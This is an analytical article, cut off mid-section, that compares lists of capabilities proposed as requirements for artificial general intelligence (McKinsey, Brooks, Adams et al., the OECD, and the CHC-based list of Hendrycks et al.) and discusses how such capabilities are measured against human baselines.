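# Capability lists for artificial general intelligence: what they require of perception, movement and social engagement, and what AI has achieved

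## What is a list of AGI capabilities?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a broad range of abilities. Researchers, companies and consultancies disagree about which abilities belong in that range, and several have published capability lists, which set out the human abilities they think an AI system must have to count as AGI. These lists typically include language and problem solving. They differ more on sensory perception, use of the hands, navigation and social interaction.

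*An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, by the consultancy McKinsey, lists seven capabilities, including fine motor skill, or precise control of the hands and fingers. It gives the example of taking keys out of a pocket, which anyone can do but very few people would let a robot hand do for them. To support a claim that robots have this ability, somebody has to turn "fine motor skill" into a task with a pass mark, measure how people do on it, test the robot under comparable conditions, and then argue that success on the task is evidence of the ability.

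The roboticist Benjie Holson supplied such a task in September 2025, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of fifteen mostly household challenges for robots. In the key challenge, someone drops a keyring with at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's palm or gripper. Without putting the keys down, the robot must line up the right one, insert it and turn it in a lock. The robot must act autonomously, and entrants must submit an uncut video at normal speed. Holson is the only human comparison, and the robot may take ten times as long as he did, so a pass shows that a robot can do the task but is no evidence that robots do it as well as people.

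Holson thought the hardest challenges might take a year or a year and a half. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026), he says the company Physical Intelligence completed most of them, including key insertion, within about three months. This result doesn't address McKinsey's example of a key in a pocket, which people find by touch. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensing and work entirely from camera images, which can show a key in a gripper but not one in a pocket. Asked how robots could get around that, Holson said that nobody knows yet. The problem is one of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Turning a key in a lock measures part of fine motor skill, and probably the part best suited to cameras.

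### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

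The term spread separately from Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin, also an AI researcher, were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

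Goertzel had a reservation about the word "general", because every real system is better at some problems than at others and none is completely general. People are the obvious reference point for how general a system must be, so Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions for Google DeepMind and pointed out that this one does not specify which tasks or which people. A capability list is an attempt to specify the tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, the way to specify it is to break human cognition into its parts and test an AI on each.

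### Other ways to define AGI

A list of capabilities is one of several ways to judge whether a system is an AGI, and the oldest alternative is a single test. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge converses in text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Some language models now pass versions of it, and Morris and colleagues conclude that it is not a sufficient criterion, partly because it has often shown how easily people are fooled. Other single tasks are harder to fake. In the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Failing such a task may well show that a system is not an AGI, but passing it would leave most human abilities untested.

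Economic definitions of AGI are based on work rather than a list of abilities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". One advantage of this approach is that economic value is already measured. Morris and colleagues object that some things people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined economic value, and that a system might be able to do a job for years before law or custom allows its use. A system could also have every ability on a list and still not meet the economic definition. Hendrycks and colleagues say their list describes human-level AI and not "economy-level" AI, because an ordinary well-educated adult lacks most of the specialised know-how that an economy needs.

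The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it has not met before, and rejects performance as the measure of it. He created the ARC-AGI puzzles to try to measure this efficiency. By his definition, a system that plays excellent chess after millions of practice games has shown skill but rather little intelligence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that these are different quantities and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A list is useful because it shows where a system fails, for example that it can describe a scene but cannot remember it the next day. However, a list built from human abilities may fit machines badly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which presents a list from Google DeepMind, concedes that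 some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems, and that those systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving by laser ranging.

### The systems under test

Most of the evidence involves three kinds of model. A language model learns from very large amounts of text, then takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Physical Intelligence, for example, built its π0 model to output low-level motor commands directly.

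Engineers usually teach a robot model by demonstration. A person steers the robot through a job hundreds of times by remote control, called teleoperation, and the engineers train the model on the recordings. A video of a teleoperated robot therefore shows the skill of the person at the controls. The model normally starts with some knowledge of teapots and water from earlier training on text and images, but that knowledge is not enough by itself, so skill at describing pictures is poor evidence that a model can handle objects. On Holson's challenges, Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52% for its own robot-trained model. A standard vision-language model that the company fine-tuned without that broad robot training completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average.

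### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. It lets researchers compare AI systems with each other, but comparing them with people also requires a human baseline, which is the scores of a described group of people on the same test under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want this group to be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. The result is the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms.

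Actual human baselines are usually more modest. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning for vision-language models, describes its small baseline well. Thirty adults answered the same 60 items on laptops, with no time limit, and were scored by the same rule as the models. They could zoom in on images but could not use calculators, AI, internet search or scratch drawings. Because they were a convenience sample, their results can help check that the items make sense to people but are not enough to estimate what people in general can do.

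*CogArena* (2026) puts AI agents through ten behavioural experiments from psychology, but it takes nearly all its human figures from published studies, and no people were tested on the new versions of the tasks. On visual recognition, this probably favours the machines, because the new images are likely easier than the photographs in the source study, and people would likely score higher on them. *What is a Digital Robot Judge (DR.J)?* (2024), from the robotics institute MIRMI at the Technical University of Munich, describes a fairer comparison for hand skills, in which researchers measured people and robots on the same tasks, including inserting and turning keys. Robots lagged in overall dexterity but could greatly exceed human speed at particular tasks when engineers gave them purpose-built tools.

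Even a careful baseline depends on who is in it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that researchers tend to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students or collaborators. They propose to grade each test item against the whole world's population instead. If a share p of all people would answer an item correctly, its level is

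L = −log_B(p).

With the base B set to 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2, so a given level means the same thing for reasoning as for knowledge. The weak point is the estimate of p, the proportion of people who can solve an item. Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues have a language model extrapolate from the people who took the tests. They also drop every item that needs visual material, so the scale does not yet cover vision, use of the hands or movement.

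Public benchmarks are also vulnerable to contamination. Developers train models on enormous collections of text that may include the test items and their answers, so a model can score well without having the ability being tested. Burnell and colleagues recommend private, held-out items and an independent audit, and note that many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that regulators who rely on benchmark scores require organisations to disclose whether anyone has checked for contamination, how hard the items are and when the test last had a substantive update. Organisations could disclose this without revealing the live items.

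### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

If a system succeeds at a task in 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding all five times. A demonstration video is evidence that the system can succeed at least once, but an employer, or a person with a robot in the kitchen, cares whether it succeeds every time.

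Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the difference for software agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task of two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. Their score for consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. Consistency was low across all the models, and many agents also did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service and hardly any on general assistance. Two benchmarks are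 a narrow base for these findings, and a different set-up around each model might have changed the results.

Robots show the same gap, perhaps more sharply. Physical Intelligence says it is relatively easy to get a vision-language-action model to succeed some of the time and quite hard to make it succeed reliably. Holson cautions that a robot that has just performed impressively might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

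### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability lists concern what a system is able to do. What it will tend to do when left to itself is a separate matter, which researchers call its propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success is

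P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a how sharply the item separates weak from strong, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity such as caution, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one. This gives a hill, with success likely only between a lower and an upper limit.

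Their example is a choice between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of 500 dollars and an overcautious one takes the certain 10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. In their experiments with six families of language models, measurements of capability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since extended the method beyond the four propensities they tested.

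The distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do matters for social engagement. A system might be able to tell that a caller is distressed and still tend to carry on with its script. It would pass a test item on recognising emotion, but the caller would be no better off. Burnell and colleagues regard such tendencies, which they call propensities, as critical for decisions about deployment but leave them out of their list.

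### Three questions for every item

For each item on a capability list, we can ask whether other lists include it, whether it can be measured, and whether an AI system has reached the human level. A "no" to one question does not settle the others. Hendrycks and colleagues omit motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. On either view, a robot that can't take keys out of a pocket could still be part of an AGI, but on McKinsey's view it could not, even if its failure could be measured well.

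## What did McKinsey say AI would need, and where did its list come from?

McKinsey published its primer on AGI on 29 April 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Federico Berruti, Pieter Nel and Rob Whiteman wrote it for executives who kept seeing warnings about AGI and had to decide whether to act. They reported that many respected researchers thought AGI was decades away, but argued that even a small chance of it arriving within ten years justified paying attention. To help readers judge how far off it was, they described seven capabilities an AGI would need, gave examples, and assessed AI's progress on each.

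| Capability | Example | Verdict in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory perception | Tape or stickers on a stop sign fool a self-driving car. A person on the phone can tell that the caller is on a pavement near traffic. | Far from human-like. AI could not yet picture a place from sound. |
| Fine motor skills | Taking keys out of a pocket | Very few people would let a robot hand do it, though one had solved a Rubik's cube. |
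| Natural language understanding | Learning from books and how-to videos, including what the writer leaves unsaid | Good translations and exam results did not amount to real comprehension. |
| Problem solving | A home robot notices a blown light bulb and replaces it or calls someone. | No known system had the necessary common sense or ability to simulate what might happen. |
| Navigation | Planning actions through an imagined space | Good progress with satellite positioning and map-building, but years of work remained. |
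| Creativity | Understanding and improving its own code | AI could draw and compose, but needed further advances to reach the human level. |
| Social and emotional engagement | Reading emotion from a face or tone of voice | Call centres already used software to detect anger, but empathy was a distant prospect. |

McKinsey's list is broader than its definition of AGI, which is AI that is as capable as humans of learning intellectual tasks. Getting keys out of a pocket is not an intellectual task in the ordinary sense. The primer mentions a hypothesis that would connect the list to the definition, embodied cognition, which holds that a robot has to experience the physical world through a body like ours to develop a mind like ours. But McKinsey presents this as something researchers are exploring. If it is false, fine motor skill is useful to a robot but not required for AGI as McKinsey defines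 it.

### The 2024 version

McKinsey reissued the list in March 2024 in an explainer titled *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* The new version has eight capabilities instead of seven because it lists sight and hearing separately. The verdicts hardly changed, but several of the examples changed in ways that alter what an AI would have to do.

In 2024, braiding someone's hair and performing surgery on a loved one replaced the example of taking keys out of a pocket. Almost anyone can take out keys, but very few people can operate on a patient, so the implied standard rose from an ordinary person to a trained specialist. In 2020, the robot with the blown light bulb could either replace it or notify a repair person, and the problem solver might be software in the cloud. In 2024, the example is recognising that the bulb is out and replacing it, which requires hands. The hearing example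 also changed, from working out a caller's surroundings over the phone to telling whether a speaker is behind you or to your right. These are different abilities, because people locate a speaker largely by comparing what their two ears hear, and a phone line carries only one channel.

The 2020 text listed "some" of the capabilities that an AGI would need. The 2024 text also dropped the word "some", and lists eight capabilities that AI needs to master before achieving AGI.

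McKinsey probably didn't intend these changes to alter the standard. It could swap examples so freely because no entry in either version has a test, a pass mark or a defined group of people for comparison. The language entry requires "full comprehension" of books and articles, which many human readers don't achieve. In the social engagement entry, McKinsey concedes that people struggle to identify emotions correctly, so the human level must be well short of perfect, but it doesn't estimate that level. The fine motor entry relies on whether we would trust a robot with the job. Trust depends on what could go wrong as well as on skill, so someone might reasonably refuse a robot surgeon exactly as good as the human one.

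### Creativity as self-improvement

The creativity entry is mostly about an AI improving its own code, which isn't what people usually mean by creativity. It gives only half a sentence to pictures and music. The entry starts from a theory held by people who fear superintelligence, or AI far more intelligent than any human, that an AI that reached the human level would rapidly improve itself. McKinsey reasons that the AI would then have to understand the vast amounts of code that people wrote to build it and find novel ways to make that code better.

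Self-improvement can't be a requirement for AGI, even if the theory is right, because in the theory it takes an AI from the human level to something beyond it, and so comes after AGI. People are the standard for AGI, and most of them can't program, let alone redesign their own brains. The 2024 McKinsey explainer itself introduces rewriting code as something AI would need to exceed human intelligence. Elsewhere it mentions that generative AI was already writing code, but its creativity entry covers only ChatGPT's ability to write a sonnet.

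### Rodney Brooks's seven hard problems

This odd entry probably comes from *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, a July 2018 essay by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot. Brooks described seven things that AI could hardly do. The sixth was to write or debug a computer program, and he began that section with the same fear of an AI that rewrites its own code. McKinsey kept the argument and changed the heading to "Creativity".

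The other six also correspond, in the same order. Brooks's headings are real perception, real manipulation, reading a book, diagnosing and repairing things, relating behaviour to maps, and, after programming, bonding with humans. His essay also contains the taped stop sign, the sounds on a phone line, the keys in a pocket and the light bulb. Brooks explained the stop sign by "color constancy", our ability to see an object as the same colour under different lighting, which lets us see the sign as red even when none of its pixels in a photograph are red. Both McKinsey versions call this "color consistency", a slight error. The primer names Brooks as the source of a prediction that AGI won't arrive until 2300, and of the child-level goals described below, but the seven entries don't mention him.

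Brooks thought that projecting actions through imagined spaces was not far from what video games already did, and that it seemed closer to being achieved than anything else on the list. But in the primer, the same comparison with video games illustrates how far behind AI was.

The last item changed more. Brooks asked whether people and robots could have true empathy for each other, and described Kismet, a robot head built by the doctoral student Cynthia Breazeal. Kismet understood no English and spoke only nonsense syllables, but it responded to tone of voice, made eye contact and followed movement. That was enough for a volunteer who was new to it to take turns in conversation, show it a watch and ask whether he was standing too close. McKinsey's entry combines two requirements, that people want to interact with the robot and that the robot understands them. Kismet met the first to a surprising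 degree with almost none of the second, so the two need to be tested separately.

Brooks's essay also had a different purpose, which was to show researchers where to put their effort. Brooks wrote that many other problems were equally hard and that he chose these seven to give some range. A list of problems that were unsolved in 2018 leaves out what computers already did well, such as arithmetic and storing facts, so it can't be a full account of general intelligence. It also goes out of date as people solve the problems on it. This makes it a weak basis for saying what AGI consists of, although Brooks did think that an AI would have to overcome these problems to be as good as a human.

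### Four goals based on children

McKinsey openly credits Brooks with the four "ways to measure progress" that follow the list in the primer. They come from the companion essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), in which Brooks set these goals for AI:

- to recognise objects as well as a child of two
- to understand language as well as a child of four
- to use its hands as well as a child of six
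- to understand other people as well as a child of eight

Each goal, unlike the seven capabilities, is set at the level of children of a particular age, and Brooks described what those children can do. A two-year-old can recognise a chair unlike any she has seen before and judge whether a rock would do as a seat. When Brooks held up a key at a public talk and asked a two-year-old girl what it was, she answered "a key", though she had never seen that one. Children of four can follow a conversation with several people and know which remarks are for them without hearing their names. By six they can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and safely pick up a cat.

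The goal for eight-year-olds includes understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. Psychologists test this with the false-belief task. A child watches someone see a toy in box A and then leave the room. The experimenter moves the toy to box B and asks the child where the person will look for it when they return. To answer correctly, "box A", the child has to keep track of what the person believes as well as where the toy is.

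Brooks nevertheless refused to define the goals by tests. He wanted informed people to judge an AI system after spending a lot of time with it and with children of the right age. One reason was that competitions encourage people to game the rules. The other was that a test written for humans relies on assumptions about what else a person who passes it can do. In 1961 a program by James Slagle outperformed MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam. A student with that result could probably complete the rest of the degree, but the program could not.

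This objection raises the problem of construct validity again. It is a good objection to careless testing but a less convincing reason to do without tests. Two informed observers might spend a month with the same robot and disagree about whether it has the dexterity of a six-year-old, and Brooks gives them no way to settle the disagreement. He also relies on a performance test, the false-belief task, to explain what social understanding is. McKinsey then put the four goals under a heading about measurement without adding a method of measuring them. It judged that some were probably decades away. It thought object recognition, language and dexterity might become good enough for particular uses in the medium term, and left social understanding out of that forecast.

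### Lists made to predict automation

Other researchers had already made lists of human abilities in order to predict which jobs machines could take over. Their lists overlap with McKinsey's seven capabilities, but Brooks's essay is a much closer match, so these lists are better seen as forerunners than as sources.

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, in *The Future of Employment*, identified three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They thought that machines were unlikely to replace people in jobs that depend on these over the next decade or two, but that almost any other task could already be automated with enough data. They described creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are both new and valuable. They argued that a computer can easily produce something new, but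 that making it valuable is hard because people disagree about what is valuable and change their minds. McKinsey's main example of creativity in 2020 was programming, which Frey and Osborne had not treated as a bottleneck. They had suggested that computers might soon do much of the work of software engineers.

They also had a scale, which McKinsey's list lacks. They represented the bottlenecks by nine variables from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation requires. For manual dexterity, a low level is screwing in a light bulb, a medium level is packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible, and a high level is open-heart surgery. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm to predict those labels from the nine variables and applied it to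 702 occupations. The algorithm gives each occupation a score f, and the probability that a computer could do the job is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

To check it, they repeatedly trained the algorithm on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is evidence that the researchers' judgements were consistent with the O\*NET ratings, but it doesn't show that the judgements were right. The researchers had also labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about. The scale applies only to jobs, so it rates the dexterity a surgeon needs, but nobody had used it to rate a robot.

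In a 2017 report on automation, the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, compared technology with people on 18 capabilities used at work. According to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are coming, but you still have the edge*, people were better at nine of them: spotting new patterns, logical reasoning, creativity, coordinating with others, understanding language, moving around varied environments, and recognising, responding to and displaying emotion. Machines matched people on four and did better on five.

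Sensory perception, fine motor skills and navigation were among the 18 but not among those nine, so in 2017 McKinsey rated machines as at least equal to people on all three. Three years later, McKinsey wrote in the primer that AI was far from human-like perception, years from robust navigation, and not reliable enough to handle a set of keys. The two assessments may both have been reasonable, because the 2017 ratings were about paid work, where an employer can arrange a production line to suit the machine, while the primer's examples come mostly from everyday life. But McKinsey doesn't discuss the earlier ratings in the primer, and someone who read only the ratings would have a very different idea of what robots could do from someone who read only the primer.

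McKinsey's more recent work is closer to the primer on hands. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, with software doing 44% and robots 13%. Yee and colleagues divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities, then compared the level of each capability an activity needs with what technology can do, including in the laboratory. Ratings for each capability can't be derived from the resulting share of hours. But they write that most physical work, such as grasping delicate objects or handling surgical instruments, needs fine motor skills, dexterity and awareness of the situation that technology can't yet reproduce reliably. This is much less favourable to robots than the 2017 rating. They also think software would need to interpret intention and emotion before automation could go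 much further, which agrees with both earlier lists.

Yee and colleagues class navigation as a cognitive capability, like language and reasoning, and mobility as a physical one. This distinction is useful because a phone can find a route without being able to walk it. In a European report of the same title, Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues (2026) put the automatable share at 58% across ten countries, again using estimates of technical potential for 2024.

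### What the list is good for

McKinsey wanted the 2020 list to show executives that AGI involves more than success at one kind of task. Concrete examples do that better than a scoring rule, so it would be unfair to judge the list as a failed benchmark. McKinsey also warned that people easily mistake passing school science tests for human-level intelligence. The list includes physical and social abilities, which someone who follows only news about chatbots might forget. Most of McKinsey's practical advice, such as simplifying processes, choosing technology that supports people instead of replacing them, and making small investments, would be sensible whether or not the seven capabilities were the right ones.

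The list is less helpful for following progress, although McKinsey promised indicators for doing that. An executive who returned to it a few years later could see that a robot hand had become more impressive, but not whether it had reached the human level. McKinsey seems to have been aware of this gap, because its first recommendation to companies includes developing their own framework "for rating and tracking progress".

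## What do researchers' lists contain, and how were they made?

McKinsey took its seven capabilities almost entirely from one roboticist's essay. Four groups of researchers have made their own lists and explained how they chose the entries. One group started from theories of child development, another from the judgement of invited experts, a third from the statistics of intelligence tests, and the fourth from laboratory research on the mind. The lists overlap a good deal, but each method also produced entries that other lists lack.

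### A road map based on child development

The oldest of these lists came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that, apart from the technical problems, the greatest obstacle to AGI was the lack of a common framework for comparing results. Nearly every project that gave an AI a real or simulated body had done so in its own way, so nobody else could repeat the experiment. The group of twelve, which included Ben Goertzel, adopted AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's goal of building a general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of thousands of human jobs.

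The authors' own projects all started in different places, but they settled on human development from birth to adulthood as the starting point for their road map. The map has two axes, each taken from a classic theory of how children develop. The vertical axis follows Jean Piaget, who divided development into four stages. Infants learn to perceive, reach and grasp. From about two, children form mental images and use language, from about six they reason about categories and numbers, and from adolescence they can reason about hypothetical events. The horizontal axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children get from other people. Children learn speech and gradually turn it into silent thought, get help with tasks slightly beyond them, and inherit tools such as books and calculators.

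The list of abilities, which is separate from the map, has 14 "competency areas": perception, actuation (movement and tool use), memory, attention, learning, reasoning, planning, quantitative skill, communication, social interaction, emotion, motivation, modelling oneself and others, and building or creating things. Each area has several entries. For example, perception includes smell, taste and the sense of one's own posture, and motivation includes altruism and the ability to put off a reward.

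Adams and colleagues called their list of areas intuitive, thought that a precise one was not yet scientifically possible, and wrote that theirs was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. They wanted to stop researchers from picking a convenient test environment and testing only the abilities that suited it. They chose not to put the areas in order, because researchers who build robots usually begin with perception and movement, while those who work on logic begin with language and inference.

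To test the competencies, they proposed scenarios, each of which combines tasks with an environment:

- **Video games.** The AI learns to play a wide range of games, including some its developers have never seen, using only the picture, sound and controller.
- **Preschool.** A robot, or a character in a virtual world, plays with blocks and balls, talks with a teacher and acts out roles.
- **Reading.** The AI works through the primary-school reading curriculum, from picture books onwards, and takes the same assessments as children.
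- **Stories and scenes.** It watches a film or play and describes it in words, or turns a written story into a film sequence.
- **School.** It joins a real high-school class as an avatar on a large screen.
- **Coffee.** A robot makes coffee in a stranger's home.

The paper refers to seven scenarios but describes six, perhaps because the preschool scenario has a physical and a virtual version. The coffee scenario is a fuller version of Steve Wozniak's test. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. Adams and colleagues estimated that a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week's practice.

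A task tests one competency within one scenario. The coffee robot's response after knocking on the wrong door tests social interaction. A missing coffee pot lid tests physical reasoning, because the robot should work out that a drip pot will still work without its lid and a percolator will not. Some scenarios deliberately leave out whole areas. In the school scenario, hidden staff may do the AI's speech recognition and scene analysis, so that researchers can study classroom learning before anyone has solved perception. A pass would then be evidence about learning and social behaviour but not about seeing or hearing.

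The scoring is rough. If a system did well on tasks covering a quarter of the competency areas, in several scenarios, its makers could reasonably claim interesting progress. Half the areas would be very substantial progress, and 90% would be "almost there". This treats the areas as interchangeable. Memory, attention, learning, reasoning, planning, communication and quantitative skill make up half the list, so a system could reach the halfway mark without being able to use its hands or understand people's feelings. Adams and colleagues also recognized that engineers could handle a long list of tasks by writing a separate program for each one and adding a switch to choose between them. They recommended broad families of tasks to make this harder, but left most of the tasks and all the detailed scoring to later work.

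### Five-level scales written by experts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, made its list for governments that need to know how AI will affect jobs and schools. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed it over five years. Another 25 researchers reviewed the draft in late 2024. The OECD released the result as a trial version on 3 June 2025, leaving out a scale for consciousness that it had drafted.

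The list has nine abilities, each with a scale of five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. On the scale for manipulation, or handling objects, the OECD gives these examples:

1. moving cereal boxes in a warehouse between fixed positions
2. picking up toy blocks from a table and putting them in a container
3. setting a table for a meal
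4. unloading a dishwasher
5. helping a person get dressed

The OECD rates each ability at the highest level at which some AI system performs consistently and reliably. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to meet "most aspects" of a level, but its account of the method requires all of them. Language models reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn while in use, but they got a 3 for language because they met most of the other requirements for that level. Under the stricter wording, they would have got a 2.

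These are the ratings, which reflect the state of the art in November 2024:

| Ability | Level | What the best systems could do | What level 5 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Understand and produce meaning reliably in text, speech and images, in many languages | Catch tone and humour, think critically and pick up any language from little data |
| Social interaction | 2 | Detect emotion from tone and context, recall past encounters and adapt slightly | Fit into any social setting and work out what groups intend |
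| Problem solving | 2 | Solve complex professional problems already stated in technical terms | Identify and solve untidy real-world problems that involve people and several fields |
| Creativity | 3 | Produce valuable work that departs clearly from the training data | Match world-class creators and set its own aims |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking | 2 | Judge what it knows and make informed guesses | Manage long tasks, and know when to delegate or give up |
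| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalise from huge datasets, but not learn in real time | Combine different kinds of learning and memory, and adapt at once |
| Vision | 3 | Cope with some variation in lighting and appearance | Handle every variation a person might meet |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handle varied shapes and fairly pliable materials in controlled places with low to moderate clutter | Match a skilled person anywhere, under time pressure |
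| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Do short, well-defined tasks in mostly unchanging places | Do several complex tasks in unstructured places, and make ethical decisions |

No single system received all nine ratings. The 3 for creativity came from AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models were typically at level 2. The 2 for problem solving came from specialised software for jobs such as planning logistics. On social interaction, a language model and Sony's robot dog AIBO both got a 2, the model for its better memory for conversations and the dog for having a body. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for AGI, but under the present rule nine separate systems could meet it between them without any one of them being general.

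The quality of the evidence also varies between scales, and the rating of 3 for vision rests on much more evidence than the 2 for social interaction. For vision, three authors sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found half at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component skills, such as locating an object or analysing motion, using the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. For manipulation, one author found 11 benchmark tasks, but no benchmark that fully covered level 4 or 5. There were few tests for social interaction, so the authors judged well-known systems against the scale's descriptions.

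All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD attributes partly to how the experts built the scales. The experts put the steps AI had already taken at the bottom and the steps still to come at the top, so current systems were likely to land near the middle. Ratings of 2 for both manipulation and problem solving do not mean that AI is equally far from the human level in both.

The human level also differs between scales. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators, so most people would not reach level 5. The experts also disagreed about how hard it would be to stop language models making things up. On the knowledge scale, this problem disappears only at level 5, but on the metacognition scale a system can critically evaluate what it knows at level 3. Some examples seem out of order. A level 1 task for metacognition is deciding whether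 a soup recipe can be adapted for lactose-intolerant guests and how long it will take to cook. A level 5 task is finding a file named after an eclipse and emailing it to Jason, which most people would probably find easier.

When the experts finished their ratings, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were available only as a preview. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, particularly in problem solving. The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, but does not appear to have published new ratings by early December. OECD (2026) did use the scales to compare AI's profile on the nine abilities with what different occupations require. Administrative and other routine information work was closest to what AI can do, and work that depends on judgement, responsibility and understanding people was furthest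 from it.

### Ten domains from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to base their list on more than expert opinion, so they took it from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. CHC theory classifies human cognitive abilities. Psychologists derived it from more than a century of test results, mainly by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out which tests measure the same thing.

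Suppose a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, rotating shapes in the mind and folding shapes in the mind. People who do well on vocabulary will tend to do well on general knowledge, and people who are good at rotating shapes will tend to be good at folding them. The correlations between the word tests and the shape tests will be weaker. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce this pattern. In the simplest case, with a single factor F, a person's standardised score on test j is

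x_j = λ_j F + e_j,

where λ_j, the "loading", is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and e_j is everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between tests j and k is

r_jk = λ_j λ_k.

Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should then have a correlation of 0.56. The researcher looks for loadings whose products come as close as possible to the real correlations. If one factor can't reproduce them, as in this example, the researcher adds another. Somebody has to name the factors, because the calculation doesn't, by looking at which tests load on each one and deciding that it represents, say, verbal knowledge or spatial ability.

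Researchers can repeat the analysis on the factors themselves, which gives a hierarchy. In CHC theory, general intelligence divides into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and these divide into narrow ones, such as scanning a complex picture. Most of the major individual intelligence tests now follow this scheme, whether or not their publishers say so. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of them, Kevin McGrew, is a psychologist who has helped to develop it. They cite critics of the theory but do not discuss them.

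They adapted the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". The percentages in the table show how they divided each domain.

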